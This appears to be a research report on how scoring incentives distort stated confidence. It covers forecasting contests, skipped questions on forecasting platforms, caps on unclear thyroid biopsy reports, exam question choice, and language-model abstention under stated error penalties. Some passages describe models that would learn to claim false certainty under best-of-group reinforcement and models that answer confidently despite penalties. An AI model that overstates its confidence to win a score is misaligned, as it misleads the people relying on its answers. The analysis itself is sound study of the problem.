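Proper scoring rules are designed for forecasters who want the highest expected score. People who forecast for a living or for prizes often have other goals, such as finishing first or looking well informed. Most of them face no quota on expressing doubt, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about the effects of limiting how often a model can say "I don't know". Their closest equivalent to that answer is skipping a question.

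### When only first place counts

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two people forecast one event, and the one with the better score wins a prize. One forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance, and her rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 91% raises that chance to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens. The exaggeration barely affects her expected Brier penalty, which rises from 0.160 to 0.172.

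Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically push her reports towards 0 or 1. Her rival can respond in the same way. If a coin toss settles ties, both can end up reporting 100%. Each then wins half the time, and whoever lowered her report would win only if the event did not happen.

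Some contestants choose their forecasts strategically. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a data science platform. As Witkowski and colleagues recount, he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 forecasters. Ten forecasters were skilled and honest. Another five were equally skilled, but on the question they were least certain about, the one closest to 50%, they reported either 0% or 100% at random. Over 10,000 runs, those five were the most likely type to reach the top five places. The honest experts were the least likely, even less likely than the unskilled forecasters.

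A forecaster who is well ahead has the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) studies a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event while her rivals know nothing. Suppose there are nine events, each with one outcome that she knows has a 70% chance, and her rivals report 50% throughout. If she reports 70%, she wins as long as no more than three events turn out the other way, which happens 73% of the time. If she reports 60%, she still wins when four do, which raises her chance of winning to 90%.

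Monroe and colleagues prove that in this setting, even a contest with very many events has no equilibrium in which everyone is approximately honest. However, they find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both have a real chance of winning and are unsure enough about each other and the events.

The same incentives apply to abstentions when a model is rewarded for its rank. Suppose one question is left, a correct answer earns one point, an error loses one, a coin toss settles ties and the only rival has finished. A model that leads by one point and has 70% confidence is certain to win if it says "I don't know", but wins only 85% of the time if it answers. A model that trails by one point and has 30% confidence can't win by abstaining, but has a 15% chance if it answers. The leader therefore abstains and the trailing model guesses, although each would maximize its expected score by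 answering only when its confidence is above 50%. A quota alone doesn't create this problem, because it affects how a model distributes abstentions among its own questions and doesn't rank the model against others.

### When forecasters want to look well informed

Professional forecasters also care what clients infer about their skill. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare this motive with the motive to win a contest. In their model, forecasters share public information and each also receives a private signal. Clients later see the outcome and judge a forecaster by how close her signal seems to have been to it.

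Suppose everyone expects economic growth of 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A forecaster's private signal points to 4%, and its errors have the same standard deviation. Her honest forecast is 3%, halfway between the two. Clients who take that forecast as honest will infer that her signal was 4%. But because she expects growth of only 3%, she would rather they thought her signal was 3%, so she forecasts 2.5%.

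Clients who understand this incentive won't take her forecast at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that forecasts then can't reveal the whole signal. In the simplest informative equilibrium, the forecaster says only whether her signal was above or below 2%. A winner-take-all contest with many entrants instead gives her a reason to move her forecast away from 2%, because fewer rivals share the prize if growth turns out to be far from that figure.

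| What the forecaster wants | Forecast after a signal of 4% |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3% |
| Reputation, with clients who assume honesty | 2.5% |
| Reputation, with clients who see through her | About 2.6%, as for every signal above 2% |
| First place among many contestants | About 3.2% |

Clients can correct a contest forecast if they know how much weight the forecaster gives her signal, much as users can allow for a language model's shifted threshold. But if she reports only "above" or "below", they can't recover the detail she left out. Forecasters who want to look well informed can give such coarse reports even without a quota.

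In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani used a laboratory experiment to test how concern for reputation affects what people report. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were honest.

### Evidence from economic forecasters

Researchers can test for these distortions by checking whether forecasts predict their own errors. An honest forecast shouldn't, because it already reflects everything the forecaster knows. If forecasters exaggerate, high forecasts will tend to be too high and low ones too low. If they shade towards the common view, the pattern reverses.

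Most of the studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen review find exaggeration. In 1992, Batchelor and Dua found that economic forecasters gave too little weight to forecasts others had already published. Keane and Runkle questioned whether such results were statistically significant, because one surprise in the economy can make many forecasters wrong in the same direction. Later studies by Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt and Kutsoati allowed for these shared errors and for what was publicly known at the time, and still found that stock analysts exaggerated their forecasts of company earnings.

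The evidence that forecasters exaggerate is stronger than the evidence about why. A forecaster who sincerely overrated her own information would produce the same pattern. Forecasters who know they are skilled may also make bold forecasts to build a reputation for skill, which would fit Lamont's finding that older forecasters deviate more from the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an analysis by Stark which found that forecasters faced similar incentives in an anonymous survey, even though anonymity should remove reputational motives.

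We can infer little from these results about which questions a model would decline under a quota, because the forecasters gave a number every time. The results do suggest that professionals can overstate what they know even when nothing limits how often they express doubt.

### Rain forecasts that look strategic

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked 169,163 forecasts for 42 places in the United States over 14 months, ranging from the same day to nine days ahead. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of precipitation for the same day, precipitation occurred only 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2%, while precipitation occurred 18.0% of the time.

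Longer-range forecasts also rarely gave a 50% chance of rain. Of 16,815 forecasts made eight days ahead, 4,082 gave 60%, 1,255 gave 40% and only 95 gave 50%. Both patterns could look deliberate, because users may complain more about rain they weren't warned of than about an unexpected dry day, and a forecast of 50% can sound like "I don't know".

However, Bickel and Kim trace much of this to the company's procedures. Human forecasters rarely changed the computer system's forecasts for more than six days ahead, so the shortage of 50% forecasts at that range came from the system. Among same-day forecasts, which people did edit, a forecast of 50% was more common than one of either 40% or 60%.

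Human forecasters introduced the bias at the low end, possibly by accident. They edited the description of the weather rather than the probability, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the probability to match. The software counted any probability up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all such values as nearly equivalent. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in the later paper *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, also attribute the earlier results to the company's policies and tools.

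Neither study tested incentives, so a commercial motive remains possible. But the case shows that gaps and spikes in stated probabilities can arise without strategic reporting. This is another reason to test for bunching by comparing reports with and without a cap.

### What forecasters gain by skipping questions

Forecasting platforms usually let participants choose which questions to answer. Skipping a question resembles abstaining, but what readers can infer from a skip about a forecaster's knowledge depends on how the platform scores skipped questions.

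Suppose a platform ranks people by their average Brier penalty and leaves skipped questions out of the average. An honest forecast of q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q). Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. A forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen her average whichever way the question resolved.

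She should skip more questions as her record improves. If her average improves to 0.09, the range of probabilities she should skip widens to between 10% and 90%. Skipping a question is worth whatever she has averaged so far, whereas an abstention under the three-outcome score is always worth zero.

Grading a language model only on the accuracy of the answers it gives would create the same incentive. A model that has been right 80% of the time would lower its expected accuracy by answering a question at 75% confidence, so it would say "I don't know" even though it probably knows the answer. A cap on abstentions would help. If the model had to answer at least 80 of 100 questions, it would get the best accuracy by declining the 20 it was least confident about.

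The platform Good Judgment Open had a looser requirement of this kind in 2021. To earn the title of "superforecaster", participants had to rank in the top 2% and make more than 100 forecasts. The second condition set a minimum number of forecasts rather than a minimum share of questions, so a forecaster could still meet it by choosing questions that suited her.

Other platforms compare each forecast with those of the other participants. If they rank forecasters by their average advantage over the crowd, a forecaster should skip questions on which her advantage would be smaller than usual. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event that the crowd puts at 5% and that she knows won't happen. Reporting 0% would improve the crowd's forecast, but by so little that it would lower a good forecaster's average, so she skips the question.

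If the ranking instead adds up these advantages and counts a skipped question as zero, she should never skip. Suppose two other people forecast 20% and 60%. If she copies their average of 40%, her Brier penalty is 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. Their penalties average 0.40 and 0.20, so she gains 0.04 either way without knowing anything about the question.

| Treatment of a skipped question | What a forecaster should skip |
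|---|---|
| Left out of the average Brier penalty | Questions with probabilities too close to 50% for her record |
| Left out of the average advantage over the crowd | Questions on which her advantage is smaller than usual |
| Counted as zero in the total advantage | Nothing, since copying the crowd is at least as good |
| Filled in with the crowd's forecast | Only questions on which she has nothing to add |

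The last rule, one of the remedies Sempere and Lawsen suggest, comes closest to making a skipped question mean "I don't know any better than you do". A developer could copy it by passing any question a model skips to a second system and giving the model that system's score. A model that maximized its expected score would then abstain whenever it predicted that the second system would do better.

These results concern incentives. Sempere and Lawsen did not measure how often those incentives lead people to skip questions. They did find that at least one of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus, a platform that rewarded making many forecasts, had done worse per question than the community's combined forecast.

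Averaging scores over time can also distort reports. In 2021, Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's daily penalties over the days a question was open, so each day counted for more if the question closed early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, and otherwise the question stays open for a full year and resolves as "no". A forecaster minimizes their expected penalty by reporting 74% for the first two weeks, because those weeks make up the whole score if the event happens but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during an earlier government-funded tournament, but that other participants had voted against correcting it.

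The same mathematics applies to rationed abstentions, because whether an abstention is honest depends on its value relative to answering. A quota adds to that comparison the value of saving an abstention for later, which these forecasters didn't have to consider because they could skip as many questions as they liked.

### What it costs to make a contest honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best strategy if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

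$$f_i=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big),$$

where R is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier penalty. The subtraction comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. A forecaster can't change the other scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score.

In the contest between forecasts of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster now expects to win 50.5% of the time if she is honest and 49.9% if she reports 91%. Honesty is slightly better, but luck almost entirely decides who wins. With n forecasters, even a perfect one has at most a 2/n chance of winning this lottery.

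A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough events, it almost surely picks the best forecaster, but it guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe that the events are unrelated. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021), Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events must grow like n log n, where n is the number of forecasters, because one of many poor forecasters is likely to get lucky in a short contest. An ordinary contest among honest forecasters needs only about log n events. For 100 forecasters, that is a hundredfold difference, ignoring constant factors. They also propose a rule that matches the ordinary contest's growth rate but makes forecasters only approximately honest.

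In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used either the lotteries or this compromise, which they blame on the randomness. Their alternative uses no lottery and scores each person against a combination of the other forecasts, weighted to fit the outcomes on other questions. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who forecast 6% might then be compared with an estimate of 4% rather than with 100%. On past forecasting data, its scores predicted people's later performance better than ordinary scores did. They prove that a contest scored against the true probabilities can have an honest equilibrium, but they don't prove this for their own method, which only estimates those probabilities.

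Developers can avoid most of these problems when training a model, because they can reward every reply by its score instead of awarding a single prize. The reinforcement learning method that Bottman and Oblomkov used compares each reply's score with the average for its group of eight, which resembles Kilgour and Gerchak's subtraction and broadly preserves the incentive to be honest. Reinforcing only the best of the eight would recreate the contest. If all eight gave the same answer with different stated confidences, the most confident reply would win whenever the answer was right and the least confident whenever it was wrong. A model that was 60% confident would therefore learn to claim certainty.

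## Pathologists and exam candidates under fixed limits

Forecasters can usually express as much doubt as they like. Pathologists who read thyroid biopsies have less freedom, because official guidance recommends a limit on how often they call a sample unclear. Some exams are stricter and require every candidate to leave a fixed number of questions unanswered.

### A ceiling on unclear biopsies

To investigate a lump in the thyroid gland, a doctor draws out some cells with a fine needle, and a pathologist examines them under a microscope. *The Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology* (Cibas and Ali, 2009) sets out six standard categories for the pathologist's report, each with an estimated risk of cancer and a usual next step.

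| Report | Estimated cancer risk | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nondiagnostic | 1–4% | Repeat the biopsy with ultrasound guidance |
| Benign | 0–3% | Monitor the patient |
| Atypia of undetermined significance (AUS) | About 5–15% | Repeat the biopsy |
| Follicular neoplasm, or suspicious for one | 15–30% | Remove one lobe of the thyroid |
| Suspicious for malignancy | 60–75% | Remove one lobe or nearly all of the thyroid |
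| Malignant | 97–99% | Remove nearly all of the thyroid |

AUS is the closest of these to "I don't know". The pathologist sees abnormal cells but can't tell what they mean. Experts at the 2007 conference that led to the system debated whether to have such a category. Only the clinicians present, who would receive the reports, voted on it, and most of them wanted it.

Cibas and Ali asked pathologists to use the category "atypia of undetermined significance" (AUS) as a last resort, for about 7% of samples or fewer. They expected rates of 3% to 6% and thought higher rates probably meant overuse. The system's second edition raised the limit to 10%, according to *Prevalence of Atypia of Undetermined Significance (AUS) in Thyroid Fine Needle Aspirations* (2024). *Atypia of undetermined significance and ThyroSeq v3-positive call rates* (Mejia-Mejia, Bravo-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) still gives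 10% as the recommended maximum.

The ceiling is meant to keep the other categories useful. Pathologists have often used AUS for any sample that isn't clearly benign or malignant, as *The Role of Cytology, Histology and Molecular Pathology* explains, and this makes the biopsy less helpful in deciding what to do. Much of a biopsy's value comes from sparing patients surgery. By 2009, over half of the thyroid nodules that surgeons removed were malignant, up from 14% before needle biopsies became routine.

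In this report's terms, the ceiling is a soft quota on a practice's whole caseload. A pathologist who has used AUS often can still use it for the next sample, so there is little reason to save it for later samples. Pathologists also can't avoid the ceiling by calling an atypical sample nondiagnostic, because the rules count any sample with atypia as adequate.

Actual rates vary far more than the guidance suggests they should. *Thyroid Bethesda Category AUS/FLUS in Our Microscopes* cites a College of American Pathologists survey in which AUS made up 7.7% of diagnoses in 2011 and 8.6% in 2016. Larger analyses found rates from 0.8% to 28%. At one institution the rate doubled from 4% to 8% after the system was introduced, so having an official category for doubt may have encouraged pathologists to use it, even with a limit. Gokturk Ozcan, Gagnon and colleagues (2025) describe the category's reproducibility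 as fair at best, so some of the variation probably comes from where pathologists draw the line rather than from differences between their patients.

### Counting unclear results against malignant ones

*Exploring the atypia of undetermined significance* (2024) points out that the 10% limit lacks supporting data. A fixed limit also doesn't adjust for differences between patients. Suppose two equally skilled laboratories, one at a local clinic and one at a cancer centre, each read 1,000 samples. The clinic finds 40 malignant and 80 unclear, and the cancer centre finds 80 malignant and 160 unclear. The cancer centre exceeds the limit, with 16% unclear, only because it sees more abnormal nodules.

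Some pathologists therefore prefer to divide the number of AUS results by the number of malignant ones. Both laboratories in the example have a ratio of 2, which meets a common target of less than 3. The number of malignant results roughly indicates how many difficult samples a laboratory should expect, which helps match the quota to the base rate.

Pathologists control both numbers in the ratio, so they could also lower it by calling more samples malignant. That would be hard to hide, because the surgery that follows would show whether the diagnosis was right. Calling doubtful samples benign also lowers the ratio and is much harder to detect, so a very low ratio can also be a warning sign.

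*Exploring the atypia of undetermined significance* applied the ratio to 2,248 samples that seven pathologists had read at one laboratory. They had called 462 samples (21%) AUS and 80 malignant. The ratio of AUS to malignant results was 5.8 for the laboratory and ranged from 2.8 to 7.3 among the pathologists. Some of that spread is probably due to chance, which typically shifts the ratio by about a third when a pathologist has only about 11 malignant results, the average here.

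The study also used ThyroSeq v3, a genetic test on biopsy material, which gives some information about nodules that surgeons never remove. If a pathologist puts too many harmless samples in the unclear category, few of them should test positive, and Mejia-Mejia and colleagues mention a low positive rate as a possible sign of overuse. The positive rate ranged from 11% to 41% among the seven pathologists, but those with higher ratios tended to have higher positive rates, the opposite of what overuse would produce. They may have called samples unclear that colleagues would have called suspicious or malignant, or they may have had riskier patients, but seven pathologists are too few to tell.

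Laboratories can combine such measures and show each pathologist their own results. In *Combining molecular testing and the Bethesda category III:VI ratio*, Gokozan, Dilcher and colleagues propose using genetic results together with the ratio. UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh, reports that positive rates distinguished its pathologists more clearly than the same test's estimates of cancer risk, and suggests using those rates for personal feedback.

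### Better diagnosis or new labels

When a laboratory reports fewer unclear results, its pathologists may have become better at reading samples or may just have moved samples into neighbouring categories. The cancer rates would differ, as an invented example shows. A laboratory starts with 600 benign, 150 unclear and 50 suspicious samples, including 59 cancers in total. It then cuts the unclear group to 100 in one of three ways.

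| What happens to 50 unclear samples | Cancer rate in "benign" | Cancer rate in "unclear" | Cancer rate in "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1.0% | 12% | 70% |
| The least worrying 50, with 2 cancers, become "benign" | 1.2% | 16% | 70% |
| The most worrying 50, with 10 cancers, become "suspicious" | 1.0% | 8% | 45% |
| Better reading sorts 50 correctly into 44 benign and 6 cancers | 0.9% | 12% | 73% |

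When pathologists move samples down to "benign", the cancer rate rises in both categories, even though their diagnoses are no more accurate. Moving samples up to "suspicious" lowers the rate in both and sends more people without cancer to surgery. Pathologists can make the benign and suspicious categories more reliable at once only by reading samples more accurately.

A higher cancer rate among unclear samples is therefore weak evidence of improvement. *Reducing Unnecessary Diagnostic Hemithyroidectomies by Improving Diagnostic Accuracy of Thyroid Cytology* (Thomas, 2025) reports an audit at a British hospital trust, where the cancer rate in Thy3a, the British counterpart of AUS, rose from 17% to 25% between audit cycles. Thomas attributes the rise to more selective use of the category. The false-positive rate for indeterminate and suspicious results also fell from 65% to 25%, which Thomas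 estimates would spare 40 of every 100 patients with indeterminate results an unnecessary operation. That is a benefit if the excluded samples were harmless. But calling low-risk samples benign would also raise the cancer rate in Thy3a and lower the false-positive rate, even if it meant missing a few cancers.

To tell the difference, a laboratory would have to know how many of its "benign" patients have cancer. In the invented example, relabelling adds two missed cancers to a group of 650 people, most of whom would never have surgery, so even a careful laboratory could need years of follow-up to notice.

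The cancer rate among unclear samples is also uncertain, because surgeons operate on only some of these patients and tend to choose the more worrying ones. Cibas and Ali put the rate at 20% to 25% among patients who had surgery, but thought the true figure for all AUS results was probably closer to 5% to 15%. *Optimizing thyroid AUS nodules malignancy prediction* drew its cases from patients who had thyroid surgery in 2021, and 321 of its 356 AUS nodules were malignant. A laboratory's rate can therefore change a lot when surgeons become more or less selective, even if the pathologists change nothing.

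A second reading of the same samples gives better evidence. In *Group Consensus Review Minimizes the Diagnosis of "Follicular Lesion of Undetermined Significance"*, Jing, Knoepp and colleagues had a group of reviewers re-examine samples that had been labelled unclear and had led to surgery. The group used the unclear category less, and its diagnoses agreed better with the surgical findings. This suggests that some of the original doubt was avoidable, at least among patients whose doctors had been worried enough to operate.

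Repeating the biopsy also resolves many unclear cases, but it does so by providing new cells. *A novel marker for predicting malignancy in patients with thyroid nodules* followed 185 patients with AUS results, 89% of whom had another biopsy. Afterwards, 51.4% of the patients had a benign result and 21.6% were still unclear. These figures don't show that the first pathologist should have committed to an answer. The equivalent for a language model would be looking something up after saying "I don't know".

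Feedback alone may help pathologists agree more, though the best figures come from breast cancer. In *Grading variation in 2,934 patients with ductal carcinoma in situ*, laboratories received reports comparing their grading with that of others. Their average deviation score fell from 28.8% to 27.5% where only the laboratory got a report, and from 24.0% to 17.1% where individual pathologists got one too. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Closer agreement also doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, since pathologists can match a common rate without choosing the right cases.

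This evidence doesn't settle whether a ceiling on AUS pushes doubtful samples mainly towards "benign" or towards "suspicious". The direction probably depends on whether a pathologist worries more about missing a cancer or causing needless surgery. A language model under a quota must similarly choose among several possible answers when it can't say "I don't know".

### Exams that make candidates skip questions

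Exams provide a cleaner test of misplacement. American high school students take the Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry exam for college credit. An earlier version required them to answer three of five long questions (Patterson, 2013, *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*). This set an exact quota of two omissions, and candidates could see every question from the start. A candidate who wants the best mark should leave out the two questions she would do worst on, and she has no reason to deceive anyone about which those are.

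Normally nobody finds out how an exam candidate would have done on the questions she left out. To measure this, Wang, Wainer and Thissen (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, gave a test of 20 multiple-choice questions to 213 students who had taken the AP chemistry exam. The students said which question they preferred in each of three pairs, then answered every question.

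Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018) report in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* that, in one pair of questions, 20% of the students preferred question 12 even though it was much harder than question 11. These students did far better on question 11. Students who preferred question 11 did better on both questions than those who preferred question 12. The weaker students therefore made the worse choice, which fits the idea that people who know more about a subject are also better at seeing which questions are hard.

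If language models are similar, a quota would cause the most misplaced abstentions in the subjects a model knows least about. But the pattern isn't universal, because weaker pupils can sometimes find the easier question. Patterson cites a study by Fitzpatrick and Yen in which third- and fifth-grade pupils who chose the easiest questions tended to have below-average test scores.

### How often candidates keep the wrong question

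Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Choice Among Essay Topics*, used the same design with history essays. Students saw two topics, picked the one they felt better prepared for and then wrote on both. In US history, 32% scored higher on the topic they had rejected, and in European history 29% did. The share who chose well ranged from 61% to 92%, depending on the preferred topic.

So people with a strong incentive to choose well still kept the wrong question about three times in ten. On unfamiliar tasks, Lee and Lee's best-calibrated model misranked right and wrong answers about as often. The essay figures probably overstate how often students misjudged, though, because marks also depend on the grader and on how an essay happens to turn out. Some students may have picked the topic on which they would usually do better and had bad luck.

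The choices were still informative. Students scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the topic they preferred than on the other. Choosing at random would have given them the average of the two scores, so choosing for themselves gained them about a sixth of a standard deviation. An experiment by Powers and Bennett with the Graduate Record Examinations, a test for graduate school applicants, found a similar benefit. According to Patterson, people who chose their question scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher than people who were assigned it.

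Gabrielson and colleagues found that high school students in Georgia wrote no better persuasive essays when they could choose between two topics. If the topics were equally hard for everyone, even a student who judged their difficulty perfectly would have gained nothing by choosing. Similarly, under a quota on abstentions, a model's choice of which questions to decline matters only if it is more likely to answer some correctly than others.

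Patterson suggests that candidates may choose poorly because they fail to see which question is harder, overestimate their own ability or base their choice on something other than the mark. The order of the questions may also matter, since Bell found that candidates in a British exam in English literature tended to pick questions that came earlier in the list. An experimenter who gives a language model a list of questions and a quota should therefore shuffle the list. Otherwise, a habit of answering the first few questions could look like saving abstentions for later.

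Letting candidates choose their questions also makes their results harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues concluded that a test can offer choice and remain fair only when the choice is unnecessary. To compare candidates who answered different questions, examiners need to know how each would have done on the questions they skipped. The usual statistical methods can estimate this only if candidates can't tell which questions they would get right, and in that case choosing gains them nothing.

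Pena and colleagues describe a simulation by Bradlow and Thomas with 5,000 candidates and 200 questions. Of these questions, 150 were arranged in pairs, and candidates answered one from each pair. When candidates could tell which question they were likely to get right, the standard method underestimated the difficulty of all the questions, especially the paired ones. A developer who judged the difficulty of a question set from the questions a model chose to answer would make the same mistake.

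People may choose better if they try both questions first. In *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests*, Culpepper and Balamuta (2015) had people answer two questions and then choose one, with a payment scheme that rewarded good choices. Participants' choices were consistent with their ability and about as informative about it as their answers. The payment may have helped as much as trying both questions first.

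## Stating the cost of errors in the prompt instead of setting a quota

Exam candidates usually know how a wrong answer will be marked and guess or leave a blank accordingly, but language models usually don't have this information. Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, which adds the scoring rule to each question. For a 75% threshold, the prompt includes an instruction to abstain if the model's chance of being correct is below 75%, and a statement that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. For ordinary accuracy grading, the instruction is never to abstain and to guess if unsure.

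An open rubric tells the model the penalty for a wrong answer and sets no quota on saying "I don't know". The model therefore has no reason to save its abstentions for other questions, but the developer no longer controls how often it abstains.

Stating a penalty for errors works only if it changes how the model answers. Nobody awards points while the model is answering, so the model must either treat the scoring rule as an instruction or come from developers who trained or selected models on tests scored this way. For that reason, Kalai and colleagues want the most influential tests to adopt open rubrics. Whether today's models respond to a stated penalty also matters for quotas, because a model that doesn't respond to a penalty may not respond to the incentives a quota creates.

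### A trial on four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions at four stated thresholds. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. The table gives their average scores per question, on the scale where a correct answer earns one point and an abstention zero. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* quotes the trial's figures for the two highest thresholds.

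| Model | No penalty | Threshold 50% (error costs 1) | Threshold 75% (error costs 3) | Threshold 90% (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At the two higher thresholds, a model that always abstained would have beaten all four. Breaking even at a 90% threshold requires 90% of the answers to be right. The scores in the last column imply that at most 75% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were right, and at most 80% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but the scores alone don't show whether a model overrates its answers or has low confidence in them and gives them anyway.

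Stating the penalty in the prompt helped. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention it and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini 3 Pro gained only 0.03.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy grading with no stated rule, this lowered every model's score, and Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%. A developer who cared about accuracy rankings would have rejected the method. With open rubrics, it raised every model's score at every penalty, although when the penalty was zero, the model used the comparison to pick the better answer instead of abstaining. The gains at the higher penalties show that the models' own decisions about when to abstain could be improved.

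Open rubrics can also change which model looks more accurate. In the same authors' test, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA was 4.6 percentage points below o4-mini's because it abstained so often. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate by 1.6 points.

Newer models may handle high thresholds better. Gemini 4 Carbon has the leading score on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but that benchmark deducts only one point per error. All four models in the trial also scored above zero at that penalty, then fell below zero when the penalty was three points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their method: users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model's behaviour under an open rubric may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use.

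### Small models that ignored the threshold

A model can abstain more under a stated rule without following the rule's threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* measured the two separately in 12 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from four open models with three to eight billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The study used Kalai and colleagues' wording on factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. In half of the conditions, it added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

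| Average abstention rate | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A model that follows the rule should never abstain less when the threshold is higher.

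Abstention was already at 93% with the line, so it had little room to rise. That can't explain why it fell without the line, where it had plenty of room. Four larger or different open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates also barely changed, rising by at most 3.4 points.

Other changes in wording had much larger effects. At the 75% threshold, the abstention rate was 24% when the prompt expressed the rule as a three-point penalty, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. The rate was 55% with a line that allowed "I don't know" but gave no threshold.

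The study also checked whether models treated individual questions consistently across five thresholds. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold but answers it at 90% has broken the rule at one of them, unless its confidence changed with the threshold. Without the extra line, models made inconsistent decisions of this kind on an average of 13.5% of questions. The share was 40.1% for the final version of OLMo 3 and between 30% and 37% for its two earlier checkpoints, but below 9% for the other nine models. Those nine abstained much less often, so they had fewer chances to be inconsistent.

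These shares are hard to explain if the model compares a stable confidence with the stated threshold. They aren't simple failure rates, though, because mentioning a high threshold might change the model's confidence, and a slightly different prompt can flip a borderline reply.

To test whether the models lacked only a usable estimate of their own confidence, the study showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means that a model applied the threshold perfectly and 0 that it ignored it, the average response was 0.037. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the stated probability at which OLMo 3's final version was equally likely to answer or abstain rose only from 55% to 68%. The average response was higher, at 0.182, when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of a real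 one. Some of the models could therefore partly apply the rule to an unspecified question but hardly applied it to their own answers.

For a quota, which questions the models declined matters at least as much. With the extra line, they answered only 7% to 9% of questions, but they chose them well: 81% to 84% of those answers were right, compared with 47% if they had answered everything. The study also ranked answers by asking the model separately whether each one was true, but the top-ranked answers were not clearly more accurate.

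Without the line, the models showed some sign of misplacing their abstentions. They declined about seven more correct answers per hundred abstentions than that ranking would have at the same rate. The gap ranged from 19 more to 29 fewer, and also depended on how the study treated answers that changed between prompts.

Results were worse on a harder set of questions, where frequent abstention did not make the remaining answers trustworthy. At the 75% threshold, OLMo 3's final version abstained on 88% of 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and got all 24 of the others wrong. With no rule in the prompt, it got 6% of the questions right, so 24 picked at random would have included one or two correct answers.

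### Why penalties have so little effect

Two other studies found that much larger models also ignore stated penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models on questions in grade-school maths, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompts let the models abstain and stated a penalty of between 1 and 100 points per error. At 100 points, answering improves the expected score only above 99% confidence, yet the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of questions wrong. Models trained for extended reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't undo training that rewards any answer over none, and they put the penalty into the training reward instead.

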